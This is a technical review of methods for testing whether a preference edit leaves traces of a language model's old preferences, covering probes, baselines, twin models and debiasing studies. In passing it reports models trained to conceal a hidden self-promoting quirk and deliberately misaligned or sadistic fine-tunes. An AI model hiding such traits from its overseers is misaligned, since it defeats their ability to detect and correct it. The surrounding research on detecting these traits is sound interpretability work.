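A frozen probe did much worse in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents describing an AI with a hidden quirk, such as promoting itself. They then applied a truth probe from the original model to statements about whether various people, companies and products exist. The probe's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, then rose to 0.75 after a second round of training taught the model to conceal the quirk. That second round is unlikely to have taught the model which companies are real, so part of the original drop was probably a change in how the model encodes truth and not a loss of knowledge.

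A refitted probe's failure to find the old preference is stronger evidence that the preference is gone, but only if the probe could have found it had it remained. A few hundred examples may be too few, as with the small probe in the WMDP study. As a check, the same procedure, with the same number of options, should recover the old utilities from the original model and the new utilities from the edited one.

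### What the text gives away

A researcher can measure the content baseline by fitting the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a vector summarising its content. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the encoder and trains the encoder probe on the same utilities as the main probe.

According to the paper, an encoder trained this way may pick up some evaluation as well as description. In one test, its scores for true and false statements reversed when the prompt contained an instruction to lie. This is a problem for studying whether a model evaluates its options, but not for testing for leftover preferences, because the encoder never had the edited model's old preferences and so nothing it predicts can be a remnant of them.

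A weak baseline is a bigger worry. Tsatsos compared the harmfulness probes with a classifier that counts short strings of characters. On a test set whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words ("kill a Python process", "kill a person"), the classifier's AUC was 0.728 and the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. On prompts from a different source, the classifier scored 0.640 and the Llama-3.1-8B probe beat it by only 0.03. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

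A probe on the edited model's activations can beat a baseline that counts characters just by using the ordinary meaning of the text. When testing for preferences, the baseline should use an encoder that captures meaning at least as well as the edited model does. Otherwise, the probe's advantage may only show that the edited model captures the meaning of the tasks better. One option is to use the activations of an unrelated language model of similar size.

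If the held-out options are chosen at random, an encoder can learn that mathematics tasks tend to rank high and apply this to the mathematics tasks in the test set. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, the main probe outperformed the encoder by a larger margin when the test tasks came from a topic missing from the training set. Reporting results for both a random split and a split by topic would show how much of an apparent leftover preference is just knowledge about topics.

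Another approach is to keep the text of the options fixed and change the preference. The same paper changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography that the model is told to adopt, so that the character is either fascinated or bored by some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons using Gemma-3-27B, the task on that subject showed the largest change in probe score out of 50 tasks. The task's description can't explain the change, because it stayed the same. This shows that a probe follows a current preference, but testing for a leftover one requires a different method.

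A probe can also learn answers that the model's activations don't encode. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) check for this by giving each distinct word a random label, which the probe has to memorise. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one selectivity, and found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech. The equivalent test for utilities is to shuffle the old utilities among the options and refit the probe. If the same options appear in both the training and test sets in different wordings, the probe may score well on the shuffled utilities, in which case part of its score on the real ones comes from memorisation.

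### Holding the new preferences fixed

After an edit as mild as the citizen-assembly one, a probe could predict the old utilities fairly well by reading only the new ones. Partial correlation removes this overlap by measuring how closely two quantities move together after subtracting from each what a third predicts about it.

Here is an invented example. A probe's readout P has a correlation of 0.60 with the old utilities O and 0.70 with the new utilities N. The old and new utilities have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. The partial correlation between the readout and the old utilities, with the new ones held fixed, is

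r(P, O | N) = (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.50) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.50²)] = 0.25 / 0.62 ≈ 0.40

If the readout had tracked only the new preferences, the numerator would be zero. A value of 0.40 looks like a substantial residue.

Suppose the text encoder's predictions reach 0.35 on the same measure. The encoder has no old preferences, so text alone could produce most of the apparent leftover preference. Subtracting one score from the other leaves 0.05, but this difference doesn't measure what the activations add to the text.

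Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation would score below a baseline that uses only the word. Subtracting the baseline's score would then give a negative result, even though the representation contains information the baseline lacks. They instead fit one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together, and report the gain. In the language model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers, but this method showed that the information that the word alone doesn't supply lasted much deeper into the network.

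For preferences, this becomes a comparison of nested regressions. Each regression predicts the old utilities, and R² is the share of their variance that it explains. In the invented example, the answer also depends on how similar the probe's readout is to the encoder's predictions. If the two have a correlation of 0.80 with the new preferences held fixed, the regressions give:

| Predictors of the old utilities | R² |
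|---|---|
| New utilities | 0.250 |
| New utilities and text encoder | 0.342 |
| New utilities and probe readout | 0.373 |
| New utilities, text encoder and probe readout | 0.374 |

Without the encoder, the readout appears to add 0.123. With the encoder, it adds 0.032, so the text accounts for about three quarters of the apparent residue. If the correlation between the readout and the encoder were 0.30 instead of 0.80, the readout would add 0.074. We can't tell these two cases apart from the figures 0.40 and 0.35.

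Every R² has to be calculated on options that were not used to fit the probe or the regression, because adding predictors never lowers R² on the data used for fitting. Using the same ridge penalty for thousands of activations and the single column of new utilities could shrink that column's weight too far and attribute its effect to the activations, so it is safer to leave the column unpenalised.

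A frozen probe can produce a large partial correlation even when the model has no leftover preference. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gave Gemma-3-27B several characters to play, including a mathematician, a slacker and a power-hungry strategist. The paper fitted a probe under one character and applied it under another. After controlling for the current character's utilities, the probe's predictions had an average partial correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of the character it was fitted under.

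A model playing the mathematician was not previously a slacker, so it has no old slacker preferences to retain. The likely explanation is that each probe learns which kinds of task its own character likes and still gives them high scores. A slacker's probe, for example, may score anything that looks quick highly. A frozen probe would do the same on an edited model, so it needs the text baseline as much as a refitted probe does.

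Noise in the new utilities causes a subtler error, because controlling for an imperfect measurement leaves some of the effect behind. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate 120 days on which heat increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. The correlation between sales and deaths is 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, the spurious relationship turned up 92% of the time.

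New utilities fitted to a limited number of choices contain measurement error, like those ratings. Suppose the readout in the invented example followed only the true new preferences, and 80% of the variance in the measured new utilities was reliable. The readout's correlation with the old utilities would then be 0.70 × 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.44, and the partial correlation would be 0.14 even with no leftover preference. Noise could explain the full correlation of 0.60 only if the reliable share fell to 58%. A researcher can estimate that share by fitting the new utilities twice, on separate sets of answers. Testing more options doesn't help, since Westfall and Yarkoni show that larger samples make the spurious result more likely to pass a significance test. They recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly.

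Partial correlation removes only linear relationships. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) offers a test of whether a confounder drives a model's predictions, and the test allows for nonlinear relationships and non-normal data.

### A twin without the old preferences

The most direct control is a twin model that has the new preferences but never had the old ones. It plays the same role as the retrained model in unlearning research. Chen and colleagues define exact unlearning as requiring the unlearned model's outputs to be statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model's.

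To make a twin, a researcher takes two copies of a checkpoint saved before the model acquired the old preferences. They train one copy on the old preferences and then edit it, and train the other, the twin, only on the new preferences. They then fit a probe for the old utilities on each model. The twin never had the old preferences, so its probe can predict the old utilities only because of the text, the new preferences or the probe's own training. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the edited model counts as residue. In the airplane experiment, this kind of control raised the baseline far above chance.

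A twin also avoids the question of which text encoder is good enough, because it processes text as capably as the edited model does. But the two models must make nearly the same choices, or a difference in their new preferences could be mistaken for a residue of the old ones. Two training runs never produce exactly the same network, so several twins trained with different random seeds would show how much the probe's score varies by chance.

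Under the assumptions of Lee and Kondor's theorem, if an edited model and its twin gave the same scores on every input, their final-layer activations would contain the same information in different coordinates. A refitted linear probe would then do equally well on both, and any residue specific to the edited model would have to be in earlier layers. Real twins match only approximately and only on the prompts that someone has tried, so the last layer could still contain a residue, which might show up in the output on other prompts.

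A starting model without the old preferences is hard to find. For aversion to harmful tasks, the base model is the obvious checkpoint because a model probably learns much of that aversion in chat training, but Tsatsos cites work showing that base models already contain structure related to refusal. Other preferences, such as choosing $5,000 over a kayak, come from ordinary text, and removing their source would mean removing a large part of the training data.

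### Implanting preferences that text cannot reveal

A researcher could avoid most of these problems by giving a model arbitrary preferences first and then editing them away. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment:

1. Invent 1,000 objects with meaningless names and draw a utility for each at random.
2. Train a model to choose between pairs of objects according to those utilities, and check its choices on pairs left out of training.
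3. Fit a probe on 600 of the objects and test whether it predicts the utilities of the other 400.
4. Draw a second set of utilities, independent of the first, and train the model to choose by those instead.
5. Train a twin from the same starting checkpoint on the second set alone.
6. Apply the frozen probe to both models, refit a probe for the first set of utilities on each, and test all of them on the 400 objects.

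The model learned about all 1,000 objects, but the probe has not seen the 400 test objects. The probe can read their utilities if the model encodes the objects' utilities along a shared direction. If the model stores each utility as an isolated fact, the third step will fail, and there is no point in continuing with a linear probe.

Because the utilities are random, the names and the new preferences can predict the old preferences only by chance. Without a residue, the expected correlation is zero, with a standard error of about 0.05 for 400 test objects. If a refitted probe reached 0.30 on the edited model and 0.02 on the twin, the difference would be hard to explain without a residue. Noise in the new utilities would no longer matter much, since there is no overlap between the old and new utilities to remove.

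The implanted preference has to be strong enough to edit, and the method used to implant it may cause damage. Training on choices is the simplest method. Training on synthetic documents that describe the model's tastes might embed them more naturally, but Nutter and colleagues found that it blurs a model's existing preferences. They measure decisiveness as the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of options, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one of the two. On their scale, a model that always chooses at random scores 0 and one that is always certain scores 100. Training chat models directly on documents about a quirk lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 65.3 to 33.4 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 84.8 to 41.6.

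Their alternative, grafting, trains a weight change on the base model and then adds it to the finished chat model. With grafting, the scores fell only to 44.5 and 73.3. But before any concealment training, the grafted Llama showed the quirk much less strongly than the directly trained one, scoring 42.5 against 74.6 on their behavioural measure. Less decisive preferences would make both sets of utilities harder to measure and a leftover preference harder to find, so an implant-and-remove study should check decisiveness after each stage.

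The main weakness of this design is that random tastes for invented objects may behave more like memorised facts than like a model's ordinary preferences. An aversion to harmful tasks, for example, depends on what the tasks mean and probably draws on far more training. Finding a residue in this test would show that editing a preference can leave one, but editing an older, more meaningful preference might leave more or less. Adding a long stretch of unrelated training between implanting the preference and editing it would at least show whether the preference's age matters.

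### Traces of the edit itself

Detecting that a model has been edited is much easier than recovering what it preferred before. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random texts through models before and after narrow fine-tuning, then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

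Training on sequences of numbers had given one of the models, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats. Minder and colleagues translated the difference into a list of words that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply mentioned a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

In one study, GPT-5 acted as an investigator and tried to work out the purpose of the training for each of 33 fine-tuned models. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it had the activation differences and five queries to the models, but in only 39% without the differences, even with 50 queries.

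This is a strong result about detecting edits, but it recovers the new preference. The words "cat" and "kitty" don't show which animal the model favoured before. The method also requires the original model, and anyone who has that can measure its old preferences by asking it to choose. Nor can an average difference encode a ranking, because it is a single vector, and adding it to every option's activation shifts all the predicted utilities by the same amount.

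The traces also depend on how narrow the training data are. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade was at most 2 out of 5. The unrelated text also made some models learn the intended content less well, most clearly Llama-3.2-1B.

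## Preference probes on models whose preferences were changed

The most direct evidence on leftover preferences comes from two experiments in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Oscar Gilg and three colleagues. In both, they fitted a probe for a chat model's utilities and applied it unchanged to versions of the model with different preferences trained into the weights. Neither experiment measures a leftover preference, though the Qwen experiment needed only one more correlation to do so.

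Both experiments are in the appendices of a paper mainly about characters that a model is prompted to play. The paper's first abstract described the representation of preference as "largely shared across personas". The October 2026 revision makes the weaker claim that some preference information transfers between prompted characters and that transfer to fine-tuned models has limits.

### A probe for which task a model would rather do

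Gilg and colleagues asked models to choose between tasks, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had asked about outcomes. The tasks are 6,000 prompts from five public collections, covering real chatbot conversations, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that put two values in conflict. The language model is given two tasks and completes the one it prefers. Gilg and colleagues then fit a Thurstonian model to these choices to estimate the tasks' utilities.

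The probe uses activations from the end of a prompt that contains only one task, so it can't work by comparing two options. Gilg and colleagues trained it on 5,000 tasks and tested it on the other 1,000, using utilities from a separate round of choices. The predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.867 on Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 on Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. Both probes beat the text encoder.

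An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives an idea of how well a probe can predict preferences from the activations of a network that never had them. It compares probes fitted on the chat version of Gemma and on the pre-trained version, before chat training, to predict the chat version's utilities. On unseen topics, the chat version's probe reached 0.82 and the pre-trained version's reached 0.63, compared with 0.35 for a small text encoder. Gilg, posting as gilg_oscar, later added that the larger Qwen3 encoder came close to the pre-trained model.

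The pre-trained version may have had some of the same preferences, but the encoder did almost as well. So a correlation of about 0.6 between an edited model's activations and its old utilities would be unremarkable on tasks like these.

### Moving choices with the probe direction

To test whether this direction influences choices, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma, which means they changed its activations while it was reading a pair of tasks. At layer 23 they replaced each activation h on the first task's tokens with

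h + c·m·u

where u is the probe direction scaled to length 1, m is the average length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength. On the second task's tokens they subtracted the same amount. As c went from −0.06 to +0.06, the share of answers in which Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The swing was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign. Random directions of the same length had no effect.

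In the earlier report, steering moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though Gemma was already undecided on every pair used. The layer probably explains much of the difference, because the earlier probe came from layer 31 and a later sweep showed that steering works best between layers 17 and 26.

The revised paper calls its steering range exploratory because the researchers added the endpoint of 0.06 after seeing the results. Also, 38 of the 150 test pairs contained a task from the sweep used to choose the layer. Neither problem could plausibly produce a swing from 0.01 to 0.99.

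However, Gemma doesn't need this direction to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations at every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. This is odd, since a random direction among 5,376 dimensions should barely overlap with anything the model uses. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions, some of which the random ones disrupt.

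They also copied activations at the end-of-turn token from one run into another that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. Copying a single layer between 28 and 34 flipped more than half of the choices, but copying layer 35 flipped almost none. Probes still predict utilities well after layer 35, so a preference can remain easy to read in layers where changing it would no longer affect the choice.

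Steering failed on Qwen, even though its probe was slightly more accurate than Gemma's. The largest swing at ordinary strengths was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, and steering up to 40 times more strongly produced swings of only 0.05 to 0.17. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering one layer at a time may work poorly on Qwen because the model sends each token through only some of its parts. Still, the sadist experiment used Qwen, so even a clear trace of the old utilities in that model would not show that they could drive its choices.

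### Characters created by a prompt

Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play six characters, including one called evil that enjoys cruelty. The evil character's utilities correlate at −0.146 with those of the Assistant, which is the model without a character prompt. A probe fitted on the Assistant predicted the evil character's utilities from activations recorded under the evil prompt, with a correlation of +0.243. If the probe had still been reading out the Assistant's preferences, this correlation would have been negative, so what it read out must have changed with the character.

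The result is not very stable. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports −0.16 from the same comparison for a sadist also named Damien Kross, using a different set of tasks, a neighbouring layer and a slightly different token.

Prompted characters are useful here because the old preferences certainly still exist, since the Assistant's choices come back when the prompt is deleted. Some people think every character is a mask worn by one underlying agent. If so, the Assistant's preferences might be readable from the model's activations when it plays any other character.

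An appendix to the revised paper looks for this in the probe transfers between characters described earlier, using 30 ordered pairs that exclude the Assistant. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.674 with the utilities of the character the probe came from, 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing, and 0.375 with the Assistant's.

The probe's predictions still had a partial correlation of 0.293 with the Assistant's utilities after controlling for the current character's. But most of the characters have preferences somewhat like the Assistant's and each other's, so the researchers also controlled for the utilities of the character the probe came from. The predictions then matched the mathematician's preferences best. The Assistant's came second, about level with those of the power-hungry strategist and Aura, a character that believes it has subjective experience. Only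 the evil character's partial correlation was negative. The predictions leaned towards what most of the characters like, not specifically the Assistant's preferences.

This is limited evidence against a hidden Assistant because none of these probes was trained to detect one. A probe trained to predict the slacker's utilities need not put weight on a separate direction that encodes the Assistant's. A better test would be to refit a probe on the slacker's activations with the Assistant's utilities as the target and compare it with the text baseline.

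If that test also found nothing, it would show that a model can keep preferences in its weights without computing them under every prompt. Similarly, after a preference edit, the old preferences might be absent from the activations on prompts like those used in the edit but reappear on others. A test for leftover preferences should therefore include prompts unlike those used in the edit.

### Eleven characters trained into Llama

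Gilg and colleagues' first experiment with changed weights used eleven variants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct released by another group. Fine-tuning had given each of ten variants a character and had made the eleventh misaligned. All eleven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. This restricts the change in each matrix to a small number of directions, which may make the original probe more likely to keep working.

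They fitted a probe on the original Llama, applied it to each variant's activations, and compared the predictions with that variant's own utilities. The baseline was the correlation between the original model's utilities and the variant's. The probe beat the baseline for all eleven variants. The gain was largest for the misaligned variant, where the probe's correlation was 0.25 and the baseline was −0.14.

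For variants that resemble the original, beating this baseline is weak evidence that a probe has picked up the new preferences. Fitted utilities contain noise, and a probe trained on thousands of tasks averages some of it out. Suppose 80% of the variance in the original model's measured utilities is reliable, and their correlation with a variant's utilities is 0.70. A probe that recovered the original utilities without the noise would correlate with the variant's utilities at 0.70/√0.80, or about 0.78, which beats the 0.70 baseline even though the probe has picked up none of the new preferences.

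Noise can't explain the misaligned variant's correlation of +0.25. If the probe still returned the old utilities, the correlation would be negative, and removing noise would make it more negative. The readout therefore includes some information about the new preferences, which rules out an edit that left the probe's layer unchanged and only blocked the old preferences in later layers.

However, 0.25 is a small correlation, and it says almost nothing about the old preferences. With P, O and N again standing for the readout, the old utilities and the new ones, the two known correlations restrict the third to the range

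r(P, O) = r(P, N)·r(O, N) ± √[(1 − r(P, N)²)(1 − r(O, N)²)]

With r(P, N) = 0.25 and r(O, N) = −0.14, this range runs from −0.99 to +0.92. If the true value were 0.60, a regression of the readout on both sets of utilities would give the old ones a weight of 0.65 and the new ones 0.34, so the readout would follow the old preferences about twice as closely. If the true value were zero, the readout would reflect only the new preferences, and only weakly.

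The experiment also includes no probe refitted on each variant, so there is no upper limit to compare the original probe's scores with. If a refitted probe reached only 0.40 on the misaligned variant, the original probe's 0.25 would be a respectable share of what a probe could recover. If it reached 0.85, most of the new preferences would lie outside the original direction.

Before the paper came out, gilg_oscar described similar results from ready-made fine-tuned characters. The probes consistently beat the utility correlation, but they worked less well for characters unlike the Assistant. At the time, Gilg was still waiting for access to the misaligned model.

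### A sadist trained into Qwen

In the other experiment, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a model themselves, training Qwen-3.5-122B for one pass on 1,485 examples. Half of these were replies in the voice of a sadist, and half were bad medical and financial advice, included to keep the model coherent. Only half of the sadist's replies came with a prompt describing the character, so that the character would not depend on the prompt.

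The training changed the model's preferences as intended. The edited model picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs and refused only 4% of the time, while its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics stayed within about a point of the original's. Harmful requests and attempts to manipulate AI models now ranked among its most preferred topics, and mathematics ranked last.

A probe fitted on the edited model (the sadist) predicted that model's utilities at 0.71, compared with 0.94 for the original probe on the original model. The researchers then swapped the probes and tested them on 1,207 tasks for which they had utilities from both models. The original probe's predictions from the sadist's activations had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist probe's predictions from the original model's activations had a correlation of +0.05 with the original model's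 utilities.

They interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning installed a preference structure at least partly distinct from the Assistant's. That may be right, but they exaggerate the contrast by comparing the result with a typical range of 0.4 to 0.7 for prompted characters. That range comes from Gemma, and Gemma's own cruel character reached only 0.243.

They also recorded the sadist's activations and choices under a prompt describing the sadist, but gave the original Qwen no such prompt. The swap therefore changes the prompt as well as the weights. Another of their tests suggests that the prompt matters. In the original Qwen, the probe scores harmless tasks higher than harmful ones. With the evil prompt, this gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse, even though the weights were unchanged. Applying the original probe to the original Qwen with the sadist prompt, and to the fine-tuned Qwen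 without it, would separate the two effects.

### The comparison with the old preferences

All the published scores for the two edited models compare a readout with the preferences of the model that produced the activations. None compares an edited model's activations with its old preferences:

| Probe | Activations | Compared with | Misaligned Llama | Qwen sadist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Edited model | New utilities | 0.25 | −0.10 |
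| Fitted on the edited model | Edited model | New utilities | Not reported | 0.71 |
| Fitted on the edited model | Original model | Old utilities | Not reported | +0.05 |
| Original (frozen) | Edited model | Old utilities | Not reported | Not reported |
| Refitted to the old utilities | Edited model | Old utilities | Not reported | Not reported |

The last two rows are the tests for a leftover preference, and Gilg and colleagues do not report either one in the main text or appendices.

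Without them, the −0.10 on Qwen is consistent with several conflicting explanations. If the fine-tuning had only blocked the old utilities in later layers, the frozen probe's score against the new utilities would roughly equal the correlation between the old and new utilities. The paper doesn't give that correlation for Qwen. If it was close to the −0.146 measured for Gemma's evil character, and the probe kept its accuracy of 0.94, the expected score would be about −0.14.

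If the fine-tuning had instead removed or moved the old utilities, the score would have been about zero. The observed score of −0.10 is close to both predictions. With 1,207 tasks, the negative correlation is probably real, but a probe that only recognised topics the Assistant liked could also produce it. Only simple re-use of the same direction looks unlikely, because that should have given a score near 0.7.

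The +0.05 is little evidence about whether the old utilities were still in the sadist's activations. It shows that the direction encoding the sadist's preferences didn't encode the original model's preferences in the original model, which would be true either way.

The researchers had the old utilities, the new utilities and the sadist's activations for the same 1,207 tasks. With little extra work, they could have correlated the frozen probe's output with the old utilities and refitted a probe.

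A high correlation would still have needed a baseline, because Gemma's probes kept an average correlation of 0.674 with the character they came from. If the frozen probe had scored 0.65 against the old utilities on the sadist, the topics of the tasks alone could have explained it. A score of 0.90 would have been much harder to dismiss, and a score near zero would at least have shown that the old preferences were no longer encoded in the same place.

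A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposed something close to the refitted test. The commenter suggested training a probe on one model's activations to predict another model's preferences, and checking that it did worse than a probe for the first model's own preferences. This was meant to show whether the original probe detects preferences or just a good description of the task. If the first model is the edited one and the second is the original, the same method tests for a leftover preference. gilg_oscar replied with a plan to try the idea on sufficiently different models.

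### Word preferences on an existing axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) began with a direction unrelated to any particular preference and asked whether preference training changed the readings along it.

The axis for Qwen3-8B comes from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the player works out the rule, each new paragraph satisfies it at some point. The axis is the average activation after that point minus the average before it. It seems to track whether things are going well. Readings drop when the model starts to doubt its solution to a math problem, and pushing the activations up along the axis makes the model correct itself less often.

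They then trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", over the others in a short list. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. After training, the copies picked the preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%. When the researchers placed each listed word in the model's reply, the preferred word had the highest reading along the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. The rate rose for 44 of the 50 words.

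Training linked the new preferences to an existing direction, but only weakly. The models chose the preferred word in 88% of trials, but that word had the highest reading along the direction in little more than a third. Most of the change in choice must have come from something other than this direction.

The axis also seems to register a preference only after the model has acted on it. In ten of the copies, Jiang and colleagues took readings from the list in the user's prompt, before the model had chosen a word. The preferred word had the highest reading in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% afterwards. Raising a word's reading in the prompt didn't make the model choose it more often. They conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable a word is.

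Another direction, called the boundary axis, looks more like a preference. It is the difference in activations between the paragraph written after the first positive feedback and the one before it. After DPO, the preferred word had the highest reading on this axis more often in both the prompt and the reply. In the untrained model, pushing a word's activations along the axis in the prompt raised the rate at which the model chose that word from 37.7% to 44.1%. This axis therefore also existed before the training, and it has a modest effect on which word the model picks.

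Jiang and colleagues didn't look for old preferences. The words in their main experiment were arbitrary, and the original model chose among them almost at random, so there were hardly any old preferences to find. In a smaller experiment, they trained ten copies to avoid words that the original model already ranked highest, which is closer to editing an existing preference. The avoided word had the lowest reading along the value axis in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%. They don't report whether the original high ranking could still be found anywhere in these copies.

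### Re-use or a new structure

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) also supports re-use. It trained models by reward and punishment in an artificial maze and reports that they used the base model's existing representation of how well things are going. Together with the boundary axis and the misaligned Llama, this makes it fairly likely that training often changes readings along existing evaluative directions. The Qwen sadist is the one clear failure, but it differs from the Llama variants in size, architecture, training data and prompt, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have to represent different preferences in a shared space, while larger ones can represent them separately.

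Two probes can have very different weights and still give similar outputs, so comparing their weights is not enough to tell whether they make similar predictions. On Gemma, the average cosine similarity between the weights of probes for different characters is only 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, yet the probes transfer well between characters. This can happen because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine similarity of −0.6, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.92 because the first number accounts for most of the variance in each output.

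Even if a fine-tuned model clearly re-uses the same direction for its new preferences, traces of the old ones could remain. Gilg and colleagues removed the probe direction from Gemma's activations, fitted a new probe to the remainder, and repeated this several times. On familiar topics, each new probe predicted the utilities almost as well as the first. An edit could therefore overwrite the main direction and leave the old utilities readable along others. But on unseen topics, accuracy collapsed once the first direction was removed. The remaining directions seem to encode which topics the model liked, and a text encoder can learn most of that from the tasks alone.

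## Biases and judgments that remain after alignment training

Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to act like a sadist with 1,485 training examples. Developers usually use far more examples to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant that follows instructions, avoids insults and refuses some requests. This alignment training changes many of the model's choices at once, so it amounts to a very large preference edit. Many developers of open models also publish the base model, so researchers can compare it with the aligned one.

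### Gender bias after debiasing

Some of the earliest evidence comes from word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. One set trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To debias such embeddings, researchers measured each word's position along the direction from "she" to "he". One method set that position to zero for every word without an inherent gender.

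Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender bias remained in debiased word embeddings. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters, which matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. The match was 85.6% for a different method, which trains embeddings from scratch and tries to confine gender to a single coordinate. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second, compared with just over 98% without debiasing.

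The bias stayed readable because words mostly kept their neighbours. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Erasing the direction that measures a bias therefore doesn't necessarily erase the information. The result is weaker evidence that the bias itself survived, because the most biased words included "petite" and "burly", whose meanings already suggest a gender. Embeddings that capture meaning at all will tend to separate such words, so tests of this kind need a content baseline.

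In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they measured the gap between how often the model classified women and men correctly, then correlated that gap with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means the model does better on people who fit their occupation's gender stereotype.

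They debiased the model by changing its training data. Subsampling discarded biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, oversampling repeated biographies to the same end, and scrubbing deleted first names and words like "he" and "wife". They then froze RoBERTa and retrained only the final classification layer on the original data. They also measured how easily a probe could learn a person's gender from the activations:

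| Training data | Ease of reading gender | Bias before retraining the last layer | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias, but most of it came back when the classification layer changed. Subsampling also reduced bias when Orgad and colleagues trained only the classification layer and left RoBERTa untouched. In that case the activations can't have changed, so the classification layer must have blocked the bias. Scrubbing hardly affected this measure of bias but left much less gender information in the activations.

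Some of the returning bias may be new, because the last layer was retrained on biased data. The bias also didn't return on every measure. On sufficiency, which measures how much the reliability of a prediction depends on the person's gender, the subsampled model's score rose only from 1.22 to 1.32, while the model trained on the original data scored 9.70. The probe results also need careful interpretation. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61 for ease of reading gender, higher than the 4.12 of the model trained on the original data. A probe can evidently pick up gender from pronouns and names in the text even if the network has learned nothing.

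### Toxic text after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a change closer to a preference edit. They used DPO on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless, to train GPT-2 medium and Llama-2-7B to favour the harmless one.

Before alignment training, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear probe that distinguished toxic from harmless internet comments with 94% accuracy. They used the probe to find weights in GPT-2 that produce toxic text. Each of GPT-2's feed-forward layers adds thousands of fixed vectors to the activations, each scaled by how strongly the input triggers it. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 vectors closest in direction to the probe, and many of them made insults or obscenities more likely.

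Lee and colleagues found that DPO reduced GPT-2's average toxicity on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. The vectors that promote toxic text were still there, but the prompts triggered them less. When the researchers made seven of these vectors much easier to trigger, toxicity rose to 0.458. A similar change in Llama-2 restored only part of its toxicity, raising it from 0.138 to at most 0.244, compared with 0.359 before DPO. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

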